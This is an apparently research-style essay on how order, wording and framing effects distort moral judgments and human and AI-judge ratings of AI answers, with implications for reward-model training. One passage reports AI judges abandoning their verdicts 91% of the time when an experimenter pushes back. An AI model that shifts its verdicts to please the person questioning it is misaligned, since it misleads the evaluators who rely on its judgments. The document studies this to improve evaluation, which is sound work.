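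### Whether principles are steadier than cases

The 2012 experiment suggested that order can affect judgments about general principles as well as verdicts on particular cases. After judging the cases, philosophers considered the doctrine of double effect, which holds that killing one person as a means of saving others is worse than killing one person as a side effect of saving them. Of those who had seen Switch before Push, 62% endorsed the doctrine, compared with 46% of those who had seen Push first. Some philosophers seemed to be adopting a principle to fit verdicts that the order had helped to produce.

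This result did not recur in 2015. Endorsement was 59% when Switch came first and 62% when Push or Drop came first, and the margin of error excluded a repeat of the original 16-point difference. However, the new experiment differed from the old one in several ways, and only 66 philosophers who didn't know the earlier research took part under conditions close to the original. That was too few to settle whether the first result was a fluke.

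Another principle did shift with the choice of cases. Schwitzgebel and Cushman asked philosophers whether harming someone face to face to help others is morally better than, worse than or the same as doing so less personally. The personal way was called better by 32% of those who had seen Drop and 22% of those who had seen Push, where the harm is vividly personal. The worked examples in rating instructions might similarly shift the standard that raters apply, even when the written criteria stay the same.

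### Asking for reasons, and for the other side's reasons

LeBoeuf and Shafir (2003), in *Deep Thoughts and Shallow Frames*, gave participants several decision problems, each in one of two wordings, and asked half of them to justify their choices. Framing effects were just as common among those who had to give a justification. People whose questionnaire answers indicated that they generally enjoy thinking hard were no less susceptible than others.

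An experiment by Wall, Crookes and colleagues (2020), in *Risky choice frames shift the structure and emotional valence of internal arguments*, may explain why. They had people list their arguments while considering the disease case. People gave more arguments for the cautious option, and gave them earlier, when the text described outcomes as lives saved rather than deaths. This difference statistically accounted for part of the difference in their choices. On this explanation, asking for reasons comes too late, because the wording has already influenced which reasons come to mind.

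Wall and colleagues also controlled which arguments people produced first, which weakened the framing effect. The procedure resembles a remedy called considering the opposite, in which people must think of arguments against their first reaction. In the reflection condition of the philosophers' experiment, by contrast, participants could begin with the arguments that came most easily and consider no others.

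A rater comparing the two answers about barely worthwhile lives could similarly write the best case for the answer they are inclined to reject before giving a verdict. But if every rater had to begin with the case for the hedged answer, the instruction would favour that answer. An evaluator could have half the raters begin with the case for one answer and half with the case for the other, and check whether the starting side affects the verdicts.

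Debiasing training is another option, but the philosophers' results give little reason to expect that just teaching people about a bias will reduce it much. Most of the philosophers already knew about framing effects, and their answers shifted anyway. Schwitzgebel and Cushman suggest training with feedback instead, or changing how choices are presented. Feedback requires a way to tell trainees when an answer is wrong, which is easy for a forecast or a sum but not for a moral dilemma.

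### The second wording: correction or contamination

The philosophers' experiment also tested what happens when the same person sees both wordings. Each participant read about one disaster described in terms of deaths and a different one in terms of lives saved, in either order. Answers to the second case were closer to an even split than answers to the first, under both wordings and for both philosophers and non-philosophers.

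Based on the published odds ratios, an estimated 82% of all participants chose the gamble when the case that counted deaths came first, and about 60% chose it when that case came second. For the case that counted lives saved, the share rose from about 39% when it came first to just under 60% when it came second. The gap between the two wordings was more than 40 percentage points among first answers and close to zero among second answers.

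People might have corrected themselves when they recognised the same problem in another wording, settling on a view that didn't depend on it. If so, evaluators could ask each rater about the same answers under two wordings and trust the later verdict.

But the same percentages could come from contamination, in which the first case simply leaves its mark on the answer to the second. Suppose half the participants repeat whatever they chose the first time, and the other half respond to the new wording as if they had never seen the old one. Among people whose second case counts deaths, the expected share choosing the gamble is

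$$\tfrac{1}{2}(39\%) + \tfrac{1}{2}(82\%) \approx 60\%$$

The calculation gives the same result for people whose second case is worded in terms of lives saved. The framing effect disappears from the second answers even though nobody has corrected for it. Half the participants repeat a choice that the first wording influenced, the other half follow the second wording, and the two influences cancel.

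A further experiment by LeBoeuf and Shafir gives some support to contamination. They gave participants both wordings of each problem. People who enjoy thinking hard were as susceptible as anyone to the wording they saw first, but their two answers were more consistent. They apparently noticed that the problems matched and tried to answer them alike, which can mean sticking to a choice that the first wording produced. It would be useful to test whether people change their first answer if allowed to after seeing the second wording. Many should do so if the second wording helped them reach a better view.

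Carry-over was more lopsided in the trolley cases. Switch had an average rating of 3.2 (slightly good) when it came first and 4.2 (slightly bad) when it followed Push or Drop. The rating for Push changed much less, from 5.5 when it came first to 5.2 when it followed Switch. People who have just condemned pushing someone in front of a boxcar may find it awkward to approve of diverting the boxcar towards someone, but people who have approved of the diversion can still condemn the push.

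This kind of carry-over need not be a mistake. The lecture notes *Framing Effects* describe Wiegmann and Waldmann's theory that one trolley case can draw attention to part of the causal structure of another. If that part matters morally, the later judgment may be better informed. Similarly, a rater who reads the hedged answer's objection about a huge population may then notice that the confident answer has no reply to it. The order has then changed the verdict by revealing a real weakness. A good procedure would give every rater the chance to see that weakness, for example by letting them reread both answers before they decide.

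Another possibility is that the two wordings of the disease case differ in meaning. Mandel (2014) argued that people may read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200", and "400 people will die" as "at least 400". On this reading, the cautious programme is better in the first wording and the gamble is better in the second, so choosing differently is rational. Schwitzgebel and Cushman reply that this reading should affect the case people see second as much as the one they see first, but it did not. They add that experts on framing effects presumably know that the numbers are meant to be exact, yet showed effects just as large. The point about experts is stronger, because seeing the second wording might make other readers realise that the numbers are exact.

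Mandel's objection matters more for rating instructions, where exact equivalence is rare. "Which answer is better argued?" and "Which answer has the more serious flaws?" sound like opposites, but an ambitious answer can be better argued overall and still contain the worst flaw. Raters who pick the same answer under both wordings may be following both instructions correctly. An evaluator therefore needs some reason to think two wordings are equivalent before treating a difference in their results as bias.

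In *Priming Effects Are Fake, but Framing Effects Are Real*, Knobe (2025) describes three intuitions that contradict one another. To Knobe, the cautious programme seems right in one wording, the gamble seems right in the other, and it is obvious that the right choice can't differ between them. Each intuition is stable, much as a visual illusion persists after the viewer knows it is one. On this view, a person who sees both wordings discovers the conflict without resolving it. Their second answer depends on which intuition they decide to give up, so neither correction nor contamination quite describes it.

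If Knobe is right, averaging over wordings fairly summarizes people's conflicting reactions, but they may have no settled opinion for the average to estimate. Kahneman concluded something similar about some framing effects, writing that "our moral intuitions are about descriptions, not about substance". According to the lecture notes that quote him, there is too little evidence to say whether this holds for ethical judgments in general.

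For an evaluator with two wordings, it is safest to show them to different raters, so that the answer to one can't influence the answer to the other. In the philosophers' experiment, the average of the first answers under the two wordings was also about 60%, so showing everyone both wordings would have made little difference to the group's result. Showing the same rater a second wording is still useful for finding out whose verdicts change, as long as the first answers are recorded separately.

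### How many people change their minds

The dispute over what framing effects imply about moral judgment depends largely on how many individual verdicts change with the frame. The philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong, who co-wrote the meta-analysis, has argued that because of these effects, moral intuitions are unreliable and nobody is justified in trusting them without independent support. If someone would call an act wrong under one description and permissible under an equivalent one, at least one of those verdicts is mistaken.

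Demaree-Cotton (2014), in *Do Framing Effects Make Moral Intuitions Unreliable?*, replied that most moral judgments would stay the same under a different order or framing. In one experiment, participants read two versions of a story in which a man lies about a defect in a car he is selling, one with a stranger as the buyer and one with a friend. Among those who read the stranger version first, 88% rated lying to the friend as worse, compared with 66% of those who read the friend version first. Demaree-Cotton takes the 22-point difference to mean that 22% of people would have changed their judgment if the order had been different, and 78% would not. Across the statistically significant effects in the studies she collected, she estimates that an average of about 80% of judgments would stay the same. She thinks this is probably good enough for a judgment to count as justified until someone gives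 a reason to doubt it.

The calculation has a weakness, which McDonald and colleagues also criticise. A difference between two groups shows the net change, and people who move in opposite directions cancel out. If 34% would switch from "worse" to "not worse" and 12% would switch the other way, the difference is still 22 points, but 46% of people have changed their judgment. In general, if shares $p$ and $q$ of the two groups give a certain answer, the share of people whose answer depends on the frame lies between

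$$|p - q| \qquad \text{and} \qquad \min(p + q,\; 2 - p - q)$$

The share of people who would change their answers is between 22% and 46% for the car sale, and between 47% and 89% for the philosophers in the disaster cases. Demaree-Cotton's figures are therefore the lowest possible estimates of that share.

She also leaves out the original disease case because she holds that choosing a programme is not the same as judging it morally. That restriction is reasonable in a debate about moral knowledge, but it is less helpful for collecting ratings of AI answers, because raters usually have to choose between two options, and the choice studies include some of the largest effects.

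The 80% figure also covers only one frame at a time. If order, wording and layout each had an independent 20% chance of determining a verdict, the chance that at least one did would be $1 - 0.8^3$, or about 49%. Demaree-Cotton acknowledges the problem but notes that nobody had tested how several frames combine. She also expects smaller effects for everyday moral questions on which people hold strong views. But many conceptual questions are unfamiliar and hard to settle, like the dilemmas.

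Giving the same people both frames directly shows how many change their answers. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2021), in *Moral framing effects within subjects*, did this for four types of moral framing, arguing that comparisons between groups can't establish the extent of the effects. They concluded that their results strengthened the case that some moral judgments are unreliable. McDonald and colleagues found a $d$ of 0.67 across experiments that gave the same people both wordings. This doesn't show a larger effect than the 0.50 found between groups, because the two figures were calculated using different measures of spread.

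Some people change their answers even when the frame stays the same. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022), in *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, asked 288 people about six dilemmas and repeated the questions six to eight days later, changing only the characters' names. On average, 14% of the judgments crossed from one side of the scale to the other, and 49% changed at least a little. Better reasons seem to explain few of these reversals. Only 19% came from people who said that thought or discussion had changed their minds, and people who had reversed a judgment once were more likely to do so again a week later.

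A study that shows people both frames a week apart needs a comparison group that sees the same frame twice, to measure how much verdicts drift on their own. A test for position bias needs repeats in the same order for the same reason. The delay reduces contamination by helping raters forget their first verdict, but it adds some noise because it allows more drift.

Counting reversals can also miss part of the effect. Andow (2016), in *Reliable but not home free?*, argues that even if most people keep the same intuition under different frames, its strength can change, and that this is a problem for moral philosophy in its own right. A rater scoring AI answers might likewise prefer the hedged answer under both wordings of the instructions, but by three points under one and half a point under the other. A count of reversals would show perfect consistency, even though the average scores could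 change enough to alter which answers rank highest.

Judgments about which considerations matter may resist framing better than verdicts on whole cases. *Are Intuitions About Moral Relevance Susceptible to Framing Effects?* (Andow, 2017) tested whether framing changes people's views on which features of a case are morally relevant. The results were mildly encouraging. They fell well short of proving that such judgments are immune, but Andow concluded that the burden of proof now lies with those who say that framing seriously distorts them. A rater's judgment that the huge-population objection bears on the question may therefore be more reliable than a verdict on whether creating a barely worthwhile life is wrong.

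## Order and wording effects found in ratings of AI answers

Order and wording might affect professional annotators of AI answers differently from the people in the dilemma experiments. Most of those people judged a handful of extreme cases, while annotators work through long runs of ordinary requests, usually with written guidelines. Several published datasets of annotators' ratings give a rough idea of how order and wording affect them, although the datasets weren't designed to measure order effects.

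### Small tilts with two possible causes

Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, had three to five annotators compare two AI answers to each of about 9,000 prompts. Annotators had to choose the better answer and rate it as slightly better, better or much better. They could reject both answers as invalid but could not call a tie. When their ratings were averaged, the second answer won 41.6% of the comparisons and the first won 36.5%. The rest averaged to a tie because the annotators disagreed.

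The researchers suggest two explanations. The answer that people read last may make a stronger impression, or stronger models may have written more of the second answers. Before comparing the answers, the annotators had also scored each one separately for helpfulness, and the second answer led by a similar margin, 39.3% to 33.9%. This is consistent with the second answers being better, but a recent impression could have raised the separate scores too. Showing half the annotators each pair in reverse order would have helped distinguish between the two explanations.

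Even if the whole gap is position bias, it is small. In the position-term model, it corresponds to a $g$ of about −0.13, which barely increases the number of ratings needed. Most of the gap comes from hesitant verdicts, with "slightly better" accounting for 3.7 of the 5.1 points.

Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) describe the position bias as low in the successor dataset, *HelpSteer3-Preference*, which has more than 40,000 comparisons. They report an average verdict of −0.003 on a scale from −3 (first answer much better) to 3 (second answer much better). The average is near zero partly because opposite biases cancel out. Verdicts on programming questions averaged −0.128, favouring the first answer, while those in the other three categories slightly favoured the second. The programming bias is about twice as large as the bias in HelpSteer2 and in the opposite direction. With 8,857 programming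 comparisons, it is very unlikely to be due to chance, but it could also have arisen because stronger models were placed first more often.

A third dataset shows a clearer preference for the first answer. In *PRIMEAPE*, Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) collected 2,205 comparisons in seven languages from 15 annotators. When annotators had a preference, they chose the first answer in 58–64% of judgments on relevance, naturalness, truthfulness and overall quality. Again, no one swapped the order for the human annotators, so the first answers may have been better.

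The order effect doesn't run in the same direction in all three datasets, which suggests that people have no universal habit of favouring one position. But individual habits can cancel out in an average. If half the raters have a pull of 1 towards the first answer and the other half have an equal pull towards the second, there is no overall tilt, yet the measured lead of a slightly better answer still shrinks by about a fifth. Detecting these habits requires verdicts from each rater in both orders.

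Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2024), in *Order Effects in Annotation Tasks*, found that annotators' judgments changed with the order in which they saw the items. This agrees with the experiment in which raters held back extreme marks at the start of a sequence. If every annotator sees the items in the same order, such effects become part of the dataset's labels.

### When the same person rates the same thing twice

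Averages over many people reveal a bias only when most of them lean the same way. Ghafouri and colleagues instead looked for cases where one person had rated nearly the same material more than once. They used the datasets PRISM, in which people score chatbots' responses in conversations, and PluriHarms, in which people rate how harmful a request to an AI is from 0 to 100.

The researchers used software to find pairs of prompts with similar meanings that the same person had rated. They called a pair inconsistent if its two scores differed by at least 15 points. In PRISM, 136 of 683 pairs (20%) were inconsistent, compared with 240 of 673 (36%) in PluriHarms.

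Many of these differences may be reasonable. In PRISM, 135 of the 136 inconsistent pairs had identical prompts, but only 65 also had identical responses, and two responses to the same prompt can deserve different scores. In PluriHarms, the 673 pairs of ratings come from seven pairs of prompts, four of which differ in ways that matter. For example, one prompt asks how a school records grades and the other asks what personal details it keeps about its pupils, so it is reasonable to rate the second as more harmful.

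The cleanest evidence from PRISM is a set of 44 cases in which the same person rated the same response from the same model to the same prompt, with scores 15 to 90 points apart. One annotator gave a chatbot's reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Ghafouri and colleagues sorted the 44 cases into four types, each of which calls for a different treatment:

| Type of response | What lies behind it | Cases | Suggested treatment |
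|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | The rater has no view and answers because the task requires it | 25 (57%) | Drop it or give it less weight |
| Constructed preference | The rater forms a view on the spot from whatever stands out | 14 (32%) | Improve the question and interpret with caution |
| Measurement artifact | The rater misread the material or misunderstood the task | 4 (9%) | Fix the task or screen the raters |
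| Genuine preference | The rater has a real view, perhaps not yet settled | 1 (2%) | Use it for training |

The scores for the greeting count as a non-attitude. An example of a constructed preference is a rater who gave 87 and later 54 to a chatbot's neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model. The reply could seem balanced or evasive, and the rater may have noticed a different side of it each time. An example of a measurement artifact is a pair of scores for a chatbot reply that repeated the user's question, which the same person rated 1 on one occasion and 47 on another.

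The percentages don't show how common each type is among ratings in general, because the researchers selected cases where the scores disagreed. They also relied heavily on content to sort the cases. If they could not imagine anyone having a real preference about an exchange, they counted its scores as a non-attitude, so unsurprisingly all 18 greetings and similar pleasantries fell into that category. Only four of the 44 cases involved ethical or political values, and the researchers classed three of these as constructed preferences and one as genuine. These four cases provide very little evidence about how people would rate an answer on barely worthwhile lives.

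### Different wordings of one request

Ghafouri and colleagues judged that three of the seven prompt pairs in PluriHarms made equally harmful requests in different words. Each person's ratings of the two prompts in a pair were within 15 points of each other in 70.8% of cases and more than 30 points apart in 16.7%. Gaps of more than 30 points occurred in 5% of cases for two harmless questions about the education of Goldman Sachs executives, 22% for two questions about finding security flaws in an app, and 24% for two requests to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems.

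The average ratings for the app questions were almost the same, 48 and 49, because shifts in opposite directions cancelled out. For the reactor requests, the averages were 80 and 65, so there the wording shifted ratings mostly in one direction.

It is hard to say how much of the 16.7% is due to wording, because nobody rated the same PluriHarms prompt twice and people's judgments drift even when the frame stays the same, as Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong found. The paired prompts also may not be fully equivalent. One reactor request asks how to increase reactivity rapidly while ignoring alarms, and the other asks how to maximise power output while suppressing automatic shutdowns. A rater might reasonably see the first as sabotage and the second as recklessness. A single researcher decided which pairs were equivalent, and the paper acknowledges that others might disagree. A follow-up survey found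 shifts of at least 15 points in two of its 15 participants (about 13%).

### What happens when inconsistent raters are dropped

The most striking claim in the paper is that removing inconsistent annotators flips the majority verdict on whether a request is harmful for 18.6% of prompts. This analysis uses a different definition of inconsistency. For each annotator and each theme, such as privacy or self-harm, the researchers calculated

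$$\text{inconsistency} = \frac{\text{variance of the annotator's ratings within the theme}}{\text{expected variance of a random set of the annotator's ratings}}$$

A value near 1 means the annotator's ratings vary as much within a theme as across all themes. The more consistent half of the annotators rated harm 13 points higher on average than the other half. The researchers then repeatedly drew panels of five annotators and took each panel's majority vote, counting a rating above 50 as "harmful".

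According to counts in an appendix, the majority label changed for 17 prompts when panels were drawn from the consistent half instead of from everyone, and for 11 when they were drawn from the inconsistent half. PluriHarms has 150 prompts, so dropping the inconsistent half changes about 11% of the labels. The published 18.6% seems to come from adding the two counts together. It would also help to know how many labels change when panels are drawn from a randomly chosen half, since some prompts are close to the threshold and any change of raters could change their labels.

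A more serious problem is that the measure may penalize careful reading. An annotator who gives 90 to every request that mentions self-harm counts as highly consistent, while one who gives 20 to a request for safety advice and 95 to a request for instructions counts as inconsistent. The analysis therefore shows that labels depend on which annotators a developer keeps, but not that the discarded annotators were worse.

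Ghafouri and colleagues argue that the inconsistencies are not just the result of careless work, because they persisted among annotators who passed attention checks and varied with wording and content. They also argue that the errors do not average out in large datasets, because less consistent raters were also more lenient, so their errors tend in the same direction. This second argument is weaker because it depends on the measure that may mistake fine distinctions for inconsistency.

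Checking for consistency is cheap for everyday requests, though some may object to the cost. In the paper's example, repeating 5% of the items in a 10,000-item task adds 500 ratings, or $250 at 50 cents each. The check would cost far more if a philosopher needed 15 minutes for each comparison. The repeats should come at least 20 items later, so that annotators don't just remember their first score.

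Another objection is that developers will need fewer human preferences as they train AI on more tasks with checkable answers. The researchers accept that this may happen, but point out that judgments about safety and values still depend on people. They also concede that nobody yet knows how common these problems are in the data companies use, or how much they affect the finished models.

### Changing the question on purpose

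A recorded dataset can't show how raters would have answered a different question. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tested the effect of changing the question, using a simple driving game instead of AI answers. Participants learned that a vehicle lost one point for each move and gained one for each coin and 50 for reaching its destination. They then compared pairs of short routes.

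One group answered "Which path do you prefer?", another "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" and a third "Which path reflects better decision-making?" The second and third questions can have different answers, because a path that collects a coin but leads away from the destination may have earned more points so far than one that heads straight there, even though the direct path reflects better decision-making.

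Asking about immediate outcomes made people's choices depend a little more on the points earned so far. The question about decision-making had no detectable effect. Each group had only nine people, so the experiment could easily have failed to detect a modest effect or given a wrong estimate of its size.

In a second version, tunnels moved the vehicle to a random place. The question "Which path do you prefer to start with?" was meant to make people consider where the vehicle ended up, but it significantly shifted their choices towards the quality of the decisions. Even researchers who choose a wording carefully can have trouble predicting its effect.

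Explicit teaching worked better than hints in the question. When the researchers taught people to calculate either points or decision quality, their choices moved clearly towards that quantity, even with ten people per group. People applied the lesson about points to an unfamiliar game, but not the lesson about decision quality, perhaps because it required harder calculations and tired them out.

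These wordings mean different things, so the results aren't strictly framing effects. The results still matter because instructions to raters are often just as vague. Given two answers about barely worthwhile lives and the question "Which answer do you prefer?", one rater may choose the answer that is more pleasant to read and another the one with the better argument. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also cite studies in which people changed their ratings because they believed an AI would learn from the ratings, so telling raters what their ratings are for is also a kind of framing.

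### Reasons for choices that nobody made

Wu's experiment suggests that asking raters to explain their choices does not reliably separate settled judgments from improvised ones. Wu secretly swapped participants' choices, and they raised no objection in 91% of the swapped trials, even though they had to justify a response they had rejected. Each participant had four such trials, and 39 of the 50 never objected.

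In one trial, a participant chose a response explaining that Lucifer became known as the "morning star" through an association with the planet Venus. The next page showed the other response, which confused Lucifer with the planet. The participant praised this second response for its "specific and accurate information" and cited a detail that appeared only in it.

Such clear reversals were in the minority. In 21% of the swapped trials, the justification drew on the response the participant had rejected. In 34.5%, it drew on the one they had originally chosen, even though it was no longer on the screen, so some memory of the first judgment survived. In another 35.5%, it was too vague to match either response, such as "Good response. I like it". Wu relied on AI models to sort most of these justifications, so the exact shares are somewhat uncertain. Nine participants never objected during the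 task but described the swap in a questionnaire at the end, so silence didn't always mean that people had missed it.

A stated reason is evidence of a stable judgment only if people without a stable judgment would be less likely to give it. In Wu's experiment, justifications for swapped choices were about as long as genuine ones and took about as much time to write. People can apparently build a reason from whatever text is in front of them. A rater who says that the hedged answer "considers more objections" may be describing it correctly without having chosen it for that reason. A better test of stability is whether the rater makes the same choice on another day, or when the answers appear in the opposite order.

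People may be harder to fool about their own convictions. Wu cites an earlier experiment in which people noticed 33–50% of the reversals made to their recorded answers on moral and political issues. A philosopher who has defended a position on population ethics would probably notice being credited with the opposite one, but might not notice a swap between two unfamiliar arguments for their own position.

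### Why errors on close pairs do more harm

Answer order is most likely to sway a rater who hesitates between two answers. To test how errors on such pairs affect a reward model, Wu reversed some of the labels in a public dataset of 160,800 comparisons and trained two small reward models on the altered data.

Random labeling errors changed which answers a reward model scored higher, but barely lowered its accuracy, the usual measure of quality. When Wu reversed 10% of the labels, the smaller model's accuracy on test pairs fell by less than one percentage point, but the answer it scored higher changed in 11% of those pairs. Reversing about 16% of the labels halved the average score gap between preferred and rejected answers. The larger model withstood about twice as many errors, and the reward models that companies use are larger than either.

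The damage from wrong labels depends on which pairs they affect. Reversing the 30% of pairs with the clearest winners changed 23% of the smaller model's preferences. Reversing the closest 30% changed 40%, nearly as many as reversing a random half of all labels (44%), which leaves no information in them. This may be because clear differences also show up in many other pairs, whose correct labels outweigh the wrong ones, while fine distinctions show up only in the close pairs.

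Wu reversed every label in the chosen group, which is harsher than most position bias would be. How close real raters come to this depends on whether the order is balanced. Suppose the hedged answer has a small lead of 0.5 and raters have a bias of 3 towards whichever answer comes first. If the confident answer is always first, 92% of the labels will be wrong, almost as bad as a full reversal. If both orders are equally common, 48% will be wrong, so the reward model learns very little from the pair but doesn't learn to prefer the worse answer.

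Wu also had a reward model choose the best of many responses after training it on labels of which half were wrong. The model's picks were no better than random ones, according to a reward model trained on the original labels. Yet the scores the model gave its own picks kept rising as it chose from more responses, so developers who watched only those scores would have thought quality was improving.

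### AI judges under the same tests

Order effects are easier to measure in AI judges than in people, because an AI judge can compare the same answers again with no memory of the first comparison. Mikhailov and colleagues swapped the order of the answers shown to twelve AI judges, all from 2025 or earlier. The judges could choose either answer or call a tie. The table shows the results for five of the judges and the average for all twelve.

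| Judge | Same verdict after the swap | Chose the first position both times | Chose the second position both times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude-Sonnet-4 | 87% | 2% | 3% |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 87% | 2% | 1% |
| GPT-5 | 83% | 1% | 6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 67% | 22% | 7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 31% | 46% | 4% |
| Average of twelve judges | 65% | 15% | 4% |

In the remaining cases, the judge called a tie in one order only. The strongest judges changed few verdicts and showed little preference for either position, while several weaker ones strongly favoured the first answer. Allowing ties makes these figures look better than they would if judges had to pick a winner, because a judge that always called a tie would be perfectly consistent. Human annotators called a tie on safety 95% of the time, so judges can easily be consistent on that criterion.

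The layout of the prompt can determine which position a judge favours. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, four AI judges compared summaries of news articles, with the article placed either before or after the summaries. In seven of the eight combinations of judge and layout, the judge leaned towards the summary next to the article. Each pair was shown in both orders. When the article came first, DeepSeek-V3.1 chose whichever summary came first both times for 52% of pairs, and whichever came second for 1%. When the article came last, the figures were 7% and 26%. A correction estimated under one layout could therefore worsen the bias under another.

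The researchers also tried to make the judges more consistent by letting them answer "equal". On its own, this increased the number of changed verdicts in six of the eight combinations, partly because judges called a pair equal in one order and chose a winner in the other. Merely mentioning the option also altered DeepSeek-V3.1's behaviour. In the article-first layout, it answered "equal" for only one of 1,200 pairs, but its rate of changed verdicts rose from 53% to 70%.

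Combining the option with a written analysis of each summary before the verdict worked better, reducing changed verdicts by 44–65% compared with judging the same four criteria without either measure. But much of this consistency came from ties. The judges called the summaries equal in both orders in 51–67% of cases and picked the same winner in both orders in only 9–29%. When they had to choose the better summary overall, they picked the same winner in both orders for 47–76% of pairs. The summaries may have been about equal, but there were no human ratings to check this against.

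*Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* compares AI judges with people, but it varies the order of the scores in a list, not the order of two answers. Balancing the order improved agreement with human scores mainly for strongly biased judges. For one such judge, the correlation with human scores rose by about 0.08, compared with about 0.02 for the least biased judge. Ten random orders did about as well as a balanced set of ten, and three orders gave about two-thirds of the improvement.

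That is to be expected if position is only one of several sources of error. Once a judge's position bias is small, removing the rest has little effect on errors from other sources, but it can still change individual outcomes. In the same study, changing the order of the scores changed which response ranked first for 15–41% of prompts.

The wording and output format of the prompt can also change which judge agrees best with human annotators. Mikhailov and colleagues gave each judge three versions of the prompt that differed in both. They ranked the judges by agreement with human annotators in each of the 35 combinations of seven languages and five criteria. The same judge came first under all three prompts in only 4 combinations.

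Adding more judges does little to correct the errors they share. The five best judges in PRIMEAPE agreed with one another more than with the human annotators. On 9% of comparisons, all five gave a verdict that the annotator had rejected, and a majority vote of the five did slightly worse than the best judge alone. Each comparison had only one human annotator, so the judges may have been right in some of these cases.

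An AI judge's explanation is no more reliable a sign of a sound verdict than a person's. Mikhailov and colleagues had people read only the judges' explanations. Where a judge had disagreed with the human annotator, readers could infer the judge's verdict from 87% of the explanations and the annotator's from 2%. The judges had argued coherently for verdicts that the annotators rejected.

Wu also told fifteen AI judges, falsely but calmly, that they had chosen the other response. Nine accepted this in at most 1.5% of trials, and the other six in 4–33%. Some seemed to reject the false claim by rereading their earlier explanation. DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 52% when the conversation contained only its verdict, without its reasoning. When the experimenter instead disagreed openly, saying that the other response was much better and asking the judge to reconsider, the typical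 judge changed its verdict 91% of the time. To find out whether an AI judge's verdict is stable, an evaluator should start a new conversation instead of questioning the old verdict.

### Correcting the reward model instead of the ratings

If developers already have a dataset and can't collect it again, they can try to allow for unreliable raters when they train the reward model. One method adds a number $k$, often called a rationality parameter, to the Bradley-Terry model:

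$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-k(r(A) - r(B))}}$$

With $k = 1$ this is the ordinary model, in which an answer that leads by one point wins 73% of the time. With $k = 3$ that answer wins 95% of the time, and with $k = 0.2$ only 55%. Developers can give each rater, or each kind of question, a different $k$. A rater with a low $k$ then has less influence on the scores. If two answers currently have equal scores, a choice by a rater with $k = 0.2$ moves those scores a fifth as far as a choice by a rater with $k = 1$.

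Adjusting $k$ for each rater can compensate for a position habit if the orders are balanced. A pull of 3 shrinks a small lead to about 18% of its true size, so setting $k$ to 0.18 for that rater restores the lead but not the lost information.

The developers also need a way to find $k$. The choices depend only on $k$ multiplied by the difference in scores, so a rater with $k = 0.5$ and a difference of 2 looks the same as a rater with $k = 1$ and a difference of 1. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues make the equivalent point that multiplying all the rewards by a constant changes only how random the choices appear. If several raters judge the same pairs, the developers can tell from the choices which raters are more random, provided that all of them are judging the same quality.

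A single value of $k$ for each person may be too crude. In PluriHarms, Ghafouri and colleagues found that inconsistency varied more between themes than between annotators, and that age, education and politics predicted almost none of it. A philosopher might judge questions about knowledge consistently but questions about population ethics inconsistently. But a separate $k$ for every question can't be estimated from choices alone, because a 55% preference could mean that the answers are close in quality or that people judge that question badly.

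Another approach gives more weight to verdicts where the rater found the choice clearer. Wang and colleagues trained a HelpSteer2 reward model in which "much better" counted three times as much as "slightly better". Its score on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, rose from 91.5 to 92.7. This weighting reduces the influence of hesitant verdicts, where most of the tilt towards the second answer appeared, but also of close pairs, whose correct labels mattered most in Wu's test. The higher score doesn't show which effect mattered more for fine distinctions.

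For a model that reads both answers together, Wang and colleagues also added copies of the training examples with the answers swapped and the labels adjusted to match. This teaches the model to ignore position. Swapping can't correct a label that was wrong because the human annotator preferred whichever answer came second, since the copy has the same mistake.

The most important assumption behind the rationality parameter, $k$, is that unreliable raters err at random. As long as $k$ is positive, the answer with the higher score must win at least half the time. If raters choose the confident answer about barely worthwhile lives in 60% of comparisons, no positive value of $k$ can give the hedged answer the higher score. A low value only increases the confident answer's estimated lead, because a 60% preference among more random raters implies a larger difference in quality.

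Handling errors that consistently favor one kind of answer requires a separate term for that bias. Developers can add one for position if they recorded the order in which each rater saw the answers. A term for confident prose is harder to justify, because developers can't tell from the choices alone whether raters are rewarding confidence or merit. They would have to decide which it was before training began, using evidence other than the ratings.

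## Hiding the source and the style of an answer from raters

Developers can test whether raters reward confidence or merit by changing what the raters see. Hiding the author is easy to defend because an argument is just as good whoever wrote it. Removing persuasive features of style, such as a confident tone, extra length, bold type or citations added for show, is riskier because it can also remove part of the argument.

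### What a name does to a rating

Peer reviewers can judge the same paper differently depending on whose name is on it. For *Nobel and Novice* (2022), Huber, Inoua and colleagues invited researchers to review a finance paper that a Nobel laureate had written with a little-known research associate. Each reviewer saw only the laureate's name, only the associate's name, or no name. Of those who saw the laureate's name, 23% recommended rejecting the paper, compared with 48% of those who saw no name and 65% of those who saw the associate's.

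Labels have a smaller effect on how people judge moral advice from an AI. Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026), in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, used 20 dilemmas from The Ethicist, a New York Times column by the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah. Participants read Appiah's advice alongside GPT-4's and chose the more useful. They picked GPT-4's 53.7% of the time when they couldn't see the sources and 46.8% when they could, so the labels put Appiah ahead. The labels lowered GPT-4's log-odds of being chosen by about 0.3, compared with 1 for a moderate position habit on the same scale used earlier.

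Another group had to choose between a human expert and an AI before seeing any advice, and chose the AI only 27.4% of the time. Reading the advice may have made people more favorable to the AI, but this group was also asked whose advice they would prefer to receive, while the others were asked which advice was more useful. Meincke and colleagues acknowledge that the different wording could explain part of the gap.

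Evaluators can also counterbalance labels by putting each label on text from each source. *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems* (2026) reports such an experiment with 500 people. Advice written by a language model averaged 4.05 for quality, against 3.46 for advice written by people, whatever the label said. Advice labelled as human averaged 3.91, against 3.60 for advice labelled as AI.

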